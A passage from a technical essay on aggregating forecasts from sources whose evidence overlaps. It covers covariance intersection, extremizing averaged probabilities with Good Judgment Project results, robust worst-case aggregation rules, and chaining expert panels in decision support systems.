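More sources make the problem worse, because the number of covariances grows faster than the number of reports. The 416 students who guessed people's weights made 8,320 guesses in total, but a full table of their variances and covariances has 86,736 distinct entries.

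When the overlap is high, small errors in the covariances also matter more, as with the econometric models. If the coordinator puts the covariance of A and B at 54 instead of 50, the weights change from 1 and 0 to 3.57 and −2.86, and the estimate rises from 60 to 68.6. Statisticians use the condition number to measure how much solving the equations can magnify errors. For A and B, it is 3.5 with a covariance of 30 and 142 with a covariance of 54.

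Satopää and colleagues deal with both problems by constraining the estimate. They calculate an ordinary table of covariances from the reports, then find the table closest to it, measured by total squared change, that meets two conditions. The overlaps must be possible, meaning that some quantity could exist for which all the reports are calibrated, and the condition number must stay below a limit. To choose the limit without outcomes, they treat each forecaster's reports in turn as if they were the truth and pick the limit at which the other forecasters' reports predict them best.

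The method was tested on simulated forecasts, with between 5 and 35 forecasters and as many questions. Using the unconstrained covariances in the updating formula typically gave a larger error than ignoring the forecasts and using the prior. The constrained version was more accurate than both the average and the median. However, the simulation followed the same model as the method, so real guesses are a better test.

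For the body weights, Satopää and colleagues first moved the most extreme guesses closer to the rest, since a few students had guessed over 1,000 pounds and others as little as 10. They drew 10,000 random groups of each size from 10 to 100 students and compared their method with the average, the median and the midpoint of those two. Their method was the most accurate for every group size above 10. It did relatively worse with 10 students, perhaps because 10 guesses give a poor estimate of the prior mean for each person.

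The improvement was small, at most about a pound on a typical error of about 21 pounds. This is roughly what one would expect, because all the students saw the same photographs. They differed less in what they knew than forecasters with different sources would, so there was less for the covariances to correct.

The same researchers checked their estimated overlaps against known facts about the forecasters. They used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers forecast political events, some alone and some in teams. The organizers had put the top 2% from the first year into special teams as "superforecasters". From forecasts alone, the method estimated that superforecasters had on average 80% of the available information, compared with 50% for members of ordinary teams and 47% for people working alone. Among the five most active forecasters, it found a relatively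 high overlap between the only two who were teammates. This is encouraging because the method had no data on who worked with whom.

The coordinator can learn only the usual overlap from a record of past reports. If A and B normally use different material but have both relied on the same leaked document this time, their record will make them look more independent than they are.

### Asking the sources what they share

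A coordinator with no record can ask A and B what they relied on. Suppose both used the same customer survey but their other evidence was separate. If A's estimates have a variance of 60 and the survey accounts for half of it, the covariance between A's and B's estimates is 30.

The coordinator can do better by also asking what estimate the survey alone would have supported. Suppose the answer is 55. If the pieces of evidence are independent and their effects add up, the combined estimate is 60 + 56 − 55 = 61, and the remaining variance is 20, compared with 28.6 if the coordinator knew only that the covariance is 30. The extra number removes all the uncertainty about the shared evidence, and neither source has to reveal what the survey found in detail.

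If the sources can't separate out the evidence they share, the coordinator can ask someone to judge the correlation. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared several ways of asking people about correlations between variables. Answers to a direct question varied less than correlations derived from other kinds of judgement. Experience with the variables and training in the method both helped somewhat, and averaging across methods could also help. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that averaging across experts generally improves accuracy much more than averaging one expert's answers across methods. Judging how much two sources' evidence overlaps may be harder than the tasks in these studies, because one source often hasn't seen what the other used.

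Sources can also have correlated errors without sharing any documents. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) lists three main causes of correlation between sensors: shared information, noise that affects both sensors, and random changes in the thing being measured. For example, two analysts who forecast a company's annual sales in January might share no data, but both will miss a strike in February. A list of the sources' documents would not reveal this correlation, or the errors that AI models with similar training may share.

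### A rule that is safe for any overlap

Engineers meet the same problem when vehicles or robots exchange estimates of where something is. Suppose two vehicles have independent estimates of a position, each with a variance of 10. The first vehicle averages them and correctly gets a variance of 5. It sends the result to the second, which combines it with its own estimate as if the two were independent and calculates a variance of 3.3. Because this counts the second vehicle's estimate twice, the true variance is 5.6, which is worse than that of the plain average.

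Forsling and colleagues simulate a car and a truck that track a van approaching a junction and share their estimates. When the car and truck treat these estimates as independent, their calculated uncertainty gradually becomes so small that new measurements have too little effect, so the estimated track overshoots when the van turns left.

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a rule called covariance intersection for use when nobody knows the correlations. It is still the standard cautious option, and a recent textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), recommends it for this situation. For two estimates m_A and m_B with error variances V_A and V_B, the coordinator chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and calculates

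precision = w/V_A + (1 − w)/V_B

estimate = (w m_A/V_A + (1 − w) m_B/V_B)/precision.

The variance it reports is one divided by the precision. It then chooses the w that makes this variance as small as possible.

The only difference from the formula for independent estimates is that the two precisions are multiplied by fractions, w and 1 − w, that add up to 1. If both reports include some evidence with precision g, the rule counts wg from one and (1 − w)g from the other, which adds up to g. It therefore counts shared evidence exactly once, even if the coordinator doesn't know what that evidence is, but it counts private evidence only in part. The coordinator doesn't have to subtract the prior because both reports contain it, so the rule counts it once too.

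For normal distributions, covariance intersection is the same as the log pool. With equal weights, it combines A's and B's estimates into an estimate of 58.2 with a variance of 44.4, as before. The expected squared error of this estimate can't exceed that variance, however much their evidence overlaps, so the log pool is useful even when the overlap is unknown.

To see why the bound holds, suppose the final estimate puts a weight of k on A and 1 − k on B. If the errors have covariance C, the expected squared error is

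k²V_A + (1 − k)²V_B + 2k(1 − k)C.

Covariance intersection replaces V_A with V_A/w and V_B with V_B/(1 − w), and then ignores C. This inflation adds x² + y² to the error, where

x = k√(V_A(1 − w)/w) and y = (1 − k)√(V_B w/(1 − w)).

C is at most √(V_A V_B), so the omitted term is at most 2xy. Since x² + y² − 2xy = (x − y)², which is never negative, the inflation adds at least as much as the covariance could. The combined estimate then follows from the usual formula for independent estimates, with the inflated variances. Forsling and colleagues give the corresponding proof for estimates of several quantities at once.

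For a single quantity, the rule's combined precision is a weighted average of the two sources' precisions, so it is highest when all the weight is on the more precise source. The rule therefore keeps A's report of 60, with a variance of 40, and ignores B. This is disappointing, but no method can guarantee an expected squared error below 40 if B's evidence might lie entirely within A's, and keeping A's report guarantees 40 in every case.

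The rule is useful when sources are good at different things. Suppose two sources estimate a ship's position. The first has error variances of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and the second has 9 and 1. With equal weights, the precision in each direction is (1/1 + 1/9)/2 = 0.556, so each variance is 1.8. The total variance falls from 10 for either source alone to 3.6, without any assumption about how the sources' errors are related. If the errors were assumed to be independent, the estimated position would be the same, but the stated variance in each direction would be 0.9.

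A coordinator could get a variance of 1 in each direction by taking the east–west figure from one source and the north–south figure from the other. This is the better choice if it only uses the two figures separately. But the two errors might be correlated, and the two variances don't show this. For example, if the coordinator adds the two coordinates, the variance of the sum could be as high as 4, rather than the 2 it would be with no correlation. Covariance intersection gives 3.6 for the sum and guarantees that the true variance of its own estimate is no higher. Forsling and colleagues make a similar point about a proposal to bound only the total of the variances, which gives a smaller figure but may lose the guarantee for combinations of the coordinates.

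They also cite a proof that no tighter bound exists if the correlations are completely unknown, and *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) claims that the rule is optimal when each source estimates only part of the problem. A coordinator can improve on the rule only if it knows something about the overlap. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) explains that extra assumptions generally reduce the set of possible covariances to guard against.

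The split version of the rule assumes that part of each source's error is independent of the other's, and inflates only the variance of the rest. Suppose two sources each have an error variance of 10, and the coordinator knows that half of it comes from independent measurement noise. Plain covariance intersection gives a combined variance of 10, no better than one source alone. The split rule with equal weights raises each variance to 5/0.5 + 5 = 15 and combines the two to get 7.5. This is the true variance if the other halves of the errors are identical, and too high otherwise. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) calls bounds of this kind "overpessimistic but computable".

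(For probabilities of events, worst-case rules need a separate treatment, because a probability comes without an error variance.)

### Reporting a range of answers

A coordinator usually knows something about the overlap, even if it doesn't know the exact amount. Suppose it is sure that A and B have at most the overlap that a covariance of 30 implies, and it uses the weights for 30. Both weights are positive, so a lower covariance can only reduce the expected squared error. The variance of 28.6 is therefore an upper limit, much better than the 40 that covariance intersection guarantees. For A and B, the coordinator can avoid understating the variance by basing it on the largest overlap it considers plausible, as long as that overlap implies a covariance of no more than 50.

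Another option is to give each possible overlap a probability and average the results. Suppose covariances of 10, 30 and 50 seem equally likely before the reports arrive. If everything is jointly normal, reports as close together as 60 and 56 are about twice as likely with a covariance of 50 as with 10, so the probabilities become 22%, 31% and 47%. Weighted by these probabilities, the average estimate is 61.0, with a variance of 31 that includes the uncertainty about which covariance is right.

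The coordinator should report how the answer changes across the plausible overlaps as well as a single average, because the average doesn't show how much depends on a guess about the overlap. For covariances from 10 to 50, the estimate ranges from 59.5 to 63.6, the variance from 6.9 to 40, and the probability that the quantity is above 55 from 77% to 99.9%. If the decision needs only 75% confidence, nobody has to investigate the overlap, but if it needs 90%, the coordinator should ask A and B what evidence they share.

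## Correcting an average probability for evidence the sources do not share

For A and B, the unknown overlap affected the variance much more than the estimate. For a yes-or-no event, the variance depends only on the probability, so an unknown overlap makes the estimate itself uncertain.

Suppose an event has a prior of 10% and two calibrated sources each report 30%. If both read the same evidence, the second report adds nothing and the right answer is 30%. Now suppose instead that their evidence is independent given the outcome. The prior odds are 1 to 9 and each source's odds are 3 to 7, so each source found evidence that multiplied the odds by (3/7)/(1/9) = 27/7, or about 3.9. Applying both factors to the prior gives

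1/9 × 27/7 × 27/7 = 81/49,

which is a probability of 62%. The average is 30% in both cases.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example with coins. Someone picks a coin at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip land heads, and each puts the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. The correct combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips, but their reports are the same in both cases.

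### How much to extremize

Extremizing corrects an average for evidence that the sources don't share. The simplest version is

estimate = prior + d × (average − prior),

where d is the extremizing factor. A factor of 1 leaves the average alone, and a larger one moves it further from the prior.

Forecasters have often moved the average towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. That amounts to assuming a prior of one half, and it can move the average in the wrong direction. In the example, it would lower the average from 30%, although both sources found evidence that the event was more likely than the prior suggested. A coordinator that knows the prior should always measure the adjustment from that prior.

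Satopää and colleagues wanted to explain why extremizing works, since earlier researchers had mostly chosen how much to extremize by trial and error. Their model has a large pool of small pieces of information, some for the event and some against, and the event happens if their total is positive. The total is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the prior is one half. Each source sees the sum of a share δ of the pieces. If that sum is x, the source reports Φ(x/√(1 − δ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

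For example, suppose two sources each have 10% of the information and report 70%. Each must have seen a sum of about 0.50. If they share no information, their sums add up to 0.995, and the pieces neither has seen have a variance of 0.8. The right probability is then Φ(0.995/√0.8), or 87%. It is higher than 70% partly because the sums add up and partly because less remains unknown.

If n equally informed sources each share a proportion λ of their information with any other source, the coordinator converts each report to a normal score, Φ⁻¹(p), and averages the scores. It then multiplies the average by

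k√(1 − δ)/√(1 − kδ), where k = n/(1 + (n − 1)λ),

and converts back. Here k is the number of independent sources that the reports are worth, as in the previous section, with the overlap in place of the correlation between errors. The table shows the results when the average score corresponds to 70% and each source has 10% of the information.

| Overlap | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
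| None | 87% | 99.98% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 82% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Complete | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Ten sources with no overlap together have all the information, so combining them gives certainty. With an overlap of one half, no number of sources would raise the combined probability above 87%. For the same overlap, the average should also be extremized more when the sources are better informed. If two sources with no overlap each had 40% of the information and both reported 70%, the combined probability would be 97%.

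Extremizing can be wrong in a particular case. Suppose both sources have read a document worth 10 points in favour of the event, and each also has private evidence worth 4 points against it. Each source's total is 6 points in favour, but all the evidence together is worth only 2, so the full-evidence estimate is closer to one half than either report. But Satopää and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, an average of normal scores needs extremizing more than half the time.

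### The Good Judgment Project forecasts

Satopää and colleagues tested their model on forecasts by 44 superforecasters of 123 events from the second year of the Good Judgment Project, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. Between 17 and 34 people forecast each event. The researchers had no track records, so they estimated δ and λ separately for each event, assuming that well-informed forecasts lie further from one half and that forecasts based on heavily overlapping information lie close together.

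| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Giving every event the overall frequency, 19% | 0.152 |
| Average probability | 0.132 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.128 |
| Average normal score | 0.128 |
| Partial information model | 0.123 |

The average probability improved on the overall frequency by 0.020, and the model by 0.029. The model was also the best calibrated of the four ways of combining forecasts. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one set of 123 questions, and Satopää and colleagues present it as an illustration rather than a thorough evaluation. The model assumed a prior of one half, although only 23 of the events happened. Some of the gain may therefore have come from moving low averages closer to zero on questions where the answer was usually no.

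Satopää and colleagues report that other studies of the project's forecasts have generally found that extremizing improves the average, but that the average of a team of superforecasters often needs little or none. They attribute this to team members knowing a lot and sharing most of it. If each superforecaster has 80% of the available information, as estimated earlier, any two of them must share at least 60% of it, which is three quarters of what each knows. Forecasts from people who rated their own expertise more highly also needed less extremizing, perhaps for the same reason.

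### Averaging odds or averaging probabilities

People who combine forecasts disagree about whether to average the probabilities or take the geometric mean of the odds, and each method is right in some situations.

Suppose two sources use different models of a rare disaster. One puts the chance at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 1,000. The coordinator believes that exactly one model is right and that each is equally likely to be the right one. The probability is then the average, 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.04%. Someone who relied on that figure in many such cases would see about five times as many disasters as they expected.

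Suppose two sources have the same evidence, which supports odds of 4 to 1, but each makes an error of judgement. One doubles the odds to 8 to 1 and the other halves them to 2 to 1. The geometric mean of the odds is 4 to 1, or 80%, while the average of the probabilities is 77.8%. Averaging the log-odds cancels such errors if they are as likely to multiply the odds as to divide them by the same amount.

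Log odds are also a better scale than probabilities for extremizing when the sources have separate evidence. In the opening example, each report is 1.35 above the prior in log odds. Doubling that distance gives the correct 62%, and with three such sources the coordinator would triple it. No fixed factor works for probabilities, because the number by which the distance from the prior must be multiplied depends on the reports. In this example it is 2.6.

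The main practical objection to the geometric mean is that one extreme report can dominate it. If nine sources say 50% and a tenth says 0.1%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 33%. If the tenth says 0.0001% instead, the result falls to 20%, while the average probability stays at about 45%. Few people can tell whether their uncertainty is nearer to one in a thousand or one in a million. A report of exactly 0 would force the combined probability to 0, so Satopää and colleagues replaced reports of 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999.

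The geometric mean of the odds scored slightly better above than the average probability, 0.128 against 0.132, but the difference is too small to show which method is better. The geometric mean is also further from one half than the average when the reports lean the same way, so part of its advantage may just be mild extremizing. A coordinator would do well to combine odds when it trusts all its sources to be roughly calibrated, and to average probabilities when it suspects one of them is wrong.

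### Rules for the worst case

A coordinator that doesn't know how its sources' evidence is related could look for a rule that never does too badly. *Robust forecast aggregation* is the study of such rules. For a given arrangement of evidence, a rule's loss is the expected squared difference between its answer and the full-evidence estimate, which is the estimate of someone who knows how the evidence is structured and has seen all of it. The rule's regret is its largest loss over all the arrangements under consideration.

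*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) studies two sources and an event with an unknown prior. If the sources' evidence may be related in any way, the lowest worst-case regret is 0.25, which a coordinator can achieve by always answering 50%. No method does better because the reports may contain no information, as in the earlier example of two coins that may differ.

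The regret is much lower if one source has seen everything that the other has, even if the coordinator doesn't know which one. The plain average has a regret of 0.0625. Its worst case pairs a source that knows nothing and reports 50% with one that knows the outcome, which puts the average 25 percentage points from the truth. Following the more extreme report is worse, with a regret of at least 0.0714.

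The best rule weights each report p by 1/(p(1 − p)), the inverse of its variance, or by the square root of that weight if the reports differ by more than 0.4. For reports of 0.9 and 0.5 it gives 0.794. Its worst-case regret is 0.0225, and Arieli and colleagues prove that no rule has a lower one. To see why, suppose the coordinator receives reports of 0.191 and 0.809, and either source might be the better informed. The coordinator can only answer 0.5, which is 0.309 away from the full-evidence estimate. In the worst arrangement this happens with probability 0.236, so the expected squared error is 0.236 × 0.309² = 0.0225.

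If the sources' evidence is instead independent given the outcome, the multiplicative pool would be exactly right, but it needs the prior. Arieli and colleagues put the average of the two reports in its place, which gives a regret of 0.0260. A slightly adjusted guess at the prior gives 0.0250, and no rule can go below 0.0225. (When the reports differ by 0.4 or less, using the average as the prior turns out to be algebraically the same as weighting by 1/(p(1 − p)), so a coordinator need not decide which of the two situations it is in.)

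However, neither rule would help in the opening example, where both sources report 30%. Each rule would also return 30%, because without the prior there is no way to tell that the sources have raised their probabilities.

More sources make this problem worse. Suppose that in a large crowd three quarters of the sources report 75% and the rest report 25%. These reports could arise if the prior was 50%, each source's evidence favors the true outcome three times out of four, and the event will happen. They could also arise if the prior was 70% and the event won't happen. Knowing the prior would almost completely settle which explanation is right. Arieli and colleagues prove that without it, the best possible regret approaches 0.25 as the number of sources grows, even if their evidence is independent given the outcome.

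The high regret is less bad than it sounds. It arises because someone who knew the prior could learn so much from a large crowd. A coordinator can always do as well as a typical member of the crowd by copying one report.

### Extremizing with a known prior

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* covers estimates of any quantity, with yes-or-no events as a special case. It scores a rule by how much of the possible improvement over the prior the rule achieves, where 0 means no better than the prior and 1 means as good as an estimate based on all the evidence.

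No rule can guarantee anything above 0 unless the sources' evidence consists of substitutes, meaning that each new piece is worth less the more the coordinator already has. The two coins that may differ are complements, because either one is useless alone but both together determine the answer. Even diminishing returns on average are not quite enough. Suppose a number r is drawn at random from 1 to k and announced, and any r of the k sources could work out the answer together, while fewer than r would learn nothing. On average each source adds the same amount, so the returns never increase, but every source reports the prior unless r is 1.

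The paper therefore uses a stronger condition. If two groups of sources both learn one more source's evidence, each group must be able to predict the other's estimate at least as well as before. The table gives the guarantees under this condition and the value of the factor d that achieves the last guarantee.

| Number of sources | Trust one at random | Average | Extremized average | Factor d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
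| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.596 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 | 1.53 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 | 1.58 |

For two sources the factor is 2(√7 − 2), and no rule of any kind has a better guarantee. As the number of sources grows, the factor approaches √3, or about 1.73. The recommended factor is a compromise between the number of sources, which would be right if they all had separate evidence that added up, and 1, which would be right if they all had the same evidence.

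The payout game shows why knowing the prior helps. Reports of 11 and 10 with a prior of 7 mean that both sources have good news, and the payout is 14. If the prior had been 14, the same reports would mean that both had bad news, and the payout would be 7. A coordinator without the prior can't tell which way to move the average. The paper shows that for a family of problems like this one, no rule that ignores the prior has a better guarantee than plain averaging.

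For A and B, the average is 58 and the two-source factor gives 50 + 1.29 × 8 = 60.3. If their errors are independent given the truth, this estimate has an expected squared error of 28.8, compared with 28.6 for the best weights and 32.5 for the plain average. If A already has all of B's evidence, the expected squared error is 45.5, which is higher than the 40 from using A alone but lower than the linear pool's average variance of 47.5.

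For the event with a prior of 10% and two reports of 30%, the same factor gives 10 + 1.29 × 20 = 35.8%. This is close to 30%, the answer if the sources share all their evidence, and far from 62%, the answer if they share none. A coordinator with good reason to think the evidence is separate should combine the odds instead of using a rule that guards against every possibility.

### Sources that neglect the base rate

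All these rules assume that sources give the prior its full weight, but many people don't. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 15% of people and a test that is 80% accurate. After a positive result, the correct probability is 41%, but most people say 80% because they ignore how rare the disease is.

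Underweighting the prior is a serious fault in a single source, but it can help when two sources are combined. In the earlier example, where the event has a prior of 10%, a source that uses only the square root of the prior odds has odds of 1/3 × 27/7 = 9/7 and reports 56%. If both sources do this, multiplying their odds gives 81/49, or 62%, which is the correct answer for independent evidence. The coordinator doesn't need to know the prior, because multiplying the two square roots gives the full prior odds.

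Kong and colleagues show that the regret can be almost zero with sources like these, but is at least 0.0225 with perfectly Bayesian sources. They also propose a rule for a coordinator that doesn't know how much its sources neglect the prior. The rule's regret is at most 0.013 above the best achievable, whatever the degree of neglect.

Kong and colleagues' experiment with human participants was less encouraging. Some participants ignored the base rate, some applied Bayes's theorem correctly, and some reported little except the base rate. Over the whole sample, the simple average beat the rules designed for base-rate neglect. Some of those rules beat the average only when the researchers restricted the comparison to predictions that showed neglect. A coordinator should therefore ask its sources, where possible, whether they have included the base rate.

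### Evidence about a background condition

The figure of 62% also assumes that the evidence bears directly on whether the event happens. Often it bears instead on a background condition that makes the event more or less likely. For example, humidity and pressure readings can show that the atmosphere is in a state that brings rain half the time, but no number of such readings can settle whether it will rain.

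Suppose the event has a 50% chance under one of two possible conditions and cannot happen under the other. The first condition has a prior of 20%, so the event again has a prior of 10%. A source that reports 30% must give the first condition a probability of 60%, so its evidence has raised the odds of that condition from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of 6. Two such sources with independent evidence raise the odds by a factor of 36, to 9:1. The first condition then has a probability of 90%, and the event has a probability of 45%.

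If the event had at most a 30% chance under any condition, the right answer would be 30%, no matter how many independent sources reported that figure. A coordinator should therefore consider how likely the event could be under the most favourable condition before extremizing beyond the reports.

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* looks for a rule with low worst-case regret when the coordinator knows neither the two conditions nor the prior. One of its examples is a clinician who has an AI system's risk score and a specialist's judgement, but doesn't know the baseline risks for patients at that hospital. The proposed rule adds the log odds of the two reports and multiplies the sum by 0.585. This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds and applying a mild extremizing factor of 1.17. The rule's worst-case regret, found by numerical search, is 0.0255, and no rule can have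 a regret below 0.0234. The rules that Arieli and colleagues designed for the simpler problem have regrets of 0.030 to 0.031 on this one.

The rule pushes the average away from one half, so it turns two reports of 30% into 27%. If the prior is known to be 10%, the correction should instead raise the average, because both reports are above the prior. A coordinator that doesn't know the prior may be able to estimate it from a source's past reports, because by the first identity a calibrated source's reports on many similar questions average to the prior.

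### A combined forecast that is itself calibrated

A rule with low regret need not be calibrated. This may not matter for a single decision, but it matters if many people will use the combined probability for different purposes. In the opening example, no single answer other than the prior is sure to be calibrated. If the coordinator always answers 30% to a pair of 30% reports, it will be wrong on average when the evidence is separate. If it always answers 62%, it will be wrong on average when the evidence is shared. It could stay calibrated by passing on only one source's report, but it would lose information.

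Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, study how informative a combined forecast can be if it must be calibrated. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient. One source reports a risk of 0.3 for types 1 and 2 and 0.7 for type 3. The other reports 0.1 for type 1 and 0.6 for types 2 and 3. Both sources are calibrated, so the risk is 0.1 for type 1 and 0.7 for type 3. The risks for types 1 and 2 must average 0.3, so the risk for type 2 is 0.5. Averaging the two reports would instead give 0.20, 0.45 and 0.65 for the three types.

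The method treats each possible report as an equation about the unknown risks. Tang and Zhang prove that a computer can efficiently find a calibrated combination that nobody could improve on with the same information, provided the combined forecast may include randomness. If patients of the same type must always get the same forecast, the problem is NP-hard even with two sources, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general.

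To make this correction, the coordinator has to know how common each type of case is and how each source reports on each type. A hospital with years of records might have that information, but someone who receives only two probabilities about a one-off event would not.

### Learning the correction from past questions

With enough past questions, a coordinator could learn the best rule from the data and stop worrying about overlap. Lin and Chen worked out how many it would need. If each source can receive m different signals and there are n sources, the number of past questions required to get within ε of the lowest possible expected squared error is at least of the order of

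mⁿ⁻²/ε,

leaving out constants and logarithms. With ten possible signals and ε = 0.01, this is about 100,000 questions for five sources and ten billion for ten. The reason is that an unrestricted rule may need a separate answer for every combination of reports, and most combinations will never have come up before. If the sources' evidence is independent given the outcome, about 1/ε² questions are enough, or 10,000 here, however many sources there are.

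Few coordinators have even 10,000 comparable questions. In practice, this means fitting one or two numbers, such as an extremizing factor, and taking the form of the rule from theory. For calibrated sources, the best factor for the average is

d = (average variance of the individual reports)/(variance of the average report),

which follows from the fact that a calibrated report's covariance with the truth equals its own variance. The coordinator doesn't need the outcomes. For A and B, d is 1.05 if B's evidence lies within A's and 1.29 if their errors are independent given the truth, almost the same as the worst-case factor. If the covariance between their reports is only 10, d rises to 1.69.

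### When extremizing does harm

Extremizing an average when the sources share evidence can give a less accurate forecast than ignoring the sources altogether. Suppose the prior is 10% and two sources with the same evidence both report 30%. If the coordinator treats them as independent, it answers 62%, and its expected Brier score is 0.31 (lower is better). It would have scored 0.21 with the average and 0.25 with the prior. This mistake is likely when sources talk to each other, read the same reports or copy a published forecast.

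Overconfident sources cause a similar problem even if their evidence is separate. Suppose the prior is one half and each of two sources has evidence that doubles the odds, but exaggerates and reports 4 to 1, or 80%. The right answer is 2 × 2 = 4 to 1, which is also the average of the two reports. Averaging understates the combined evidence, and here that happens to cancel the sources' overconfidence. Multiplying the reported odds would give 16 to 1, or 94%.

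A coordinator should therefore check each source's calibration, and correct it if necessary, before extremizing the average. A coordinator with outcomes for past questions can also estimate d directly by comparing how far the outcomes and the averages were from the prior. An estimate below 1 would mean that the sources exaggerate so much that the coordinator should move their average towards the prior instead of away from it.

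## Combining sources that cover different parts of a problem

A and B estimated the same quantity. In larger problems, each source may know enough to answer only part of the question, so it reports on that part. For example, a railway company that wants to forecast next year's bill for bridge repairs might ask its engineers how many repairs there will be and its accountants what a given number of repairs would cost.

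### Chaining conditional expectations

The engineers expect 4 repairs, with a variance of 9. The accountants say that the expected cost of R repairs is 2R² thousand pounds. The cost rises faster than the number of repairs because a busy year requires overtime and outside contractors.

If the engineers pass on only their mean, the coordinator will calculate 2 × 4² = 32. The right answer is 50. By the first identity, the expected cost is the average of the conditional expected costs:

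E(C) = E[ E(C | R) ] = 2E(R²).

The average of R² is the variance plus the square of the mean, which is 9 + 16 = 25. Suppose, for instance, that there will be either 1 repair or 7, with equal probability, which gives a mean of 4 and a variance of 9. The cost will be 2 or 98, which averages 50. This is more than the cost of 4 repairs, because going from 4 repairs to 7 adds more to the cost than going from 4 to 1 saves.

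Passing on only the mean underestimates the expected cost when the cost curves upwards, as here, and overestimates it when the cost curves downwards, as it might with bulk discounts. The mean is enough when the relationship is a straight line. For example, if every repair cost 8, the expected bill would be 32 whatever the variance.

The accountants also need to report the cost conditional on the number of repairs. If they sent a single forecast of the cost, they would have to guess the number of repairs, and the coordinator could not replace their guess with the engineers' better one.

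### Working backwards from the question

Suppose the company also wants to know how uncertain the bill is. By the law of total variance,

Var(C) = E[ Var(C | R) ] + 4[ E(R⁴) − 25² ].

The coordinator now needs the accountants' conditional variance and the engineers' fourth moment, E(R⁴), which is the average of the fourth power of the number of repairs. The mean and variance don't determine the fourth moment. Both forecasts below have a mean of 4 and a variance of 9. The last column leaves out any uncertainty about the cost of a given number of repairs.

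| Number of repairs | E(R⁴) | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7, equally likely | 1,201 | 50 | 48 |
| 3 (90%) or 13 (10%) | 2,929 | 50 | 96 |

If the accountants' formula also included a fixed charge per repair, the variance would depend on the third moment too. The coordinator should therefore ask for all the moments up to the fourth. Even these may not be enough to answer other questions. For example, the chance that the bill exceeds 100 is zero in the first row and 10% in the second, and in general it depends on the whole distribution.

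So the coordinator has to work backwards from the final question to find out which summaries to request. This also works for longer chains. Suppose the number of repairs, R, depends on the number of storms, S. Meteorologists expect 2 storms, with a variance of 1, and engineers say the number of repairs after S storms has a mean of 2S and a variance of 5. The coordinator starts with the cost, 2R². Given S, the average of R² is 4S² + 5, so the expected cost is 8S² + 10. The coordinator therefore needs only the average of S² from the meteorologists. That average is 1 + 4 = 5, so the expected cost is again 50.

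This calculation assumes that storms affect the cost only through the number of repairs. If contractors also charge more in a stormy year, the accountants must report the expected cost for each combination of storms and repairs.

### Integrating decision support systems

Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015), in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, developed a general theory of such chains. An integrating decision support system collects selected summaries from several panels of experts, each responsible for one part of a problem, and uses them to calculate an expected score for each candidate policy. Smith and colleagues have in mind systems with hundreds of thousands of variables, too many for anyone to realistically hold beliefs about them all. A single model of the whole would also soon be out of date because the panels keep revising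 their parts.

Everyone involved first has to agree on which policies to compare, what kind of utility function to use (a formula that scores how good each outcome would be), and which variables depend on which. In the railway example, they have to agree that storms affect repairs and repairs affect cost. Each panel then supplies the numbers for its own part, and the others accept them.

Smith and colleagues attribute the resulting set of beliefs, which no actual person holds, to an imaginary "supraBayesian" who adopts each panel's beliefs about its own part of the problem. Unlike the supra-Bayesian coordinator of earlier sections, this one defers to each panel completely.

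A system is *adequate* if the panels' summaries determine a single score for every policy. The railway system is not adequate if the engineers send only a mean. An adequate system is *sound* if one person could coherently hold all the panels' beliefs at once. A system is *distributed* if the owner's beliefs depend only on what the panels have worked out separately.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the backward calculation with four panels, which cover food production, distribution, availability and health over two periods. The calculation starts with the health panel in the second period and ends with the production panel in the first. The final formula is long, but it consists of sums and products of a few means and variances, so a computer can quickly evaluate it for each policy.

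Comparing policies also requires assuming that the number of repairs affects the cost in the same way whatever caused it. The accountants may have learned their formula from years in which the weather determined the number of repairs. If the company now reduces repairs by strengthening its bridges, the formula still applies only if that assumption holds. Smith and colleagues give the example of using an epidemic in which nobody culled cattle to predict the effect of culling. They point out that such extrapolation is so common that people sometimes don't notice the assumption.

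### When panels can update separately

Panels keep getting new evidence, and the system would be much harder to run if all of them had to consider every finding. Leonelli, Barons and Smith (2018), in *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference*, give four conditions that together allow each panel to update alone while the whole stays coherent:

- All the evidence in use is either common to all panels or held by a panel about its own part.
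- Once a panel's own quantities are known, its private evidence gives no further information about the other panels' quantities.
- No other panel has evidence that would change a panel's beliefs about its own quantities.
- Given only the evidence that everyone shares, the panels' quantities are independent of one another.

The quantities here are the unknown features of each part, such as the average number of storms a year and the average number of repairs per storm. These two averages can be independent even though the total number of repairs depends on the number of storms.

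Leonelli and colleagues also prove a simpler test for new data. If the system is coherent to begin with, it stays coherent if and only if the likelihood (the probability of the data for each possible value of the unknown quantities) splits into a separate factor for each panel:

L(θ₁, θ₂) = L₁(θ₁) × L₂(θ₂).

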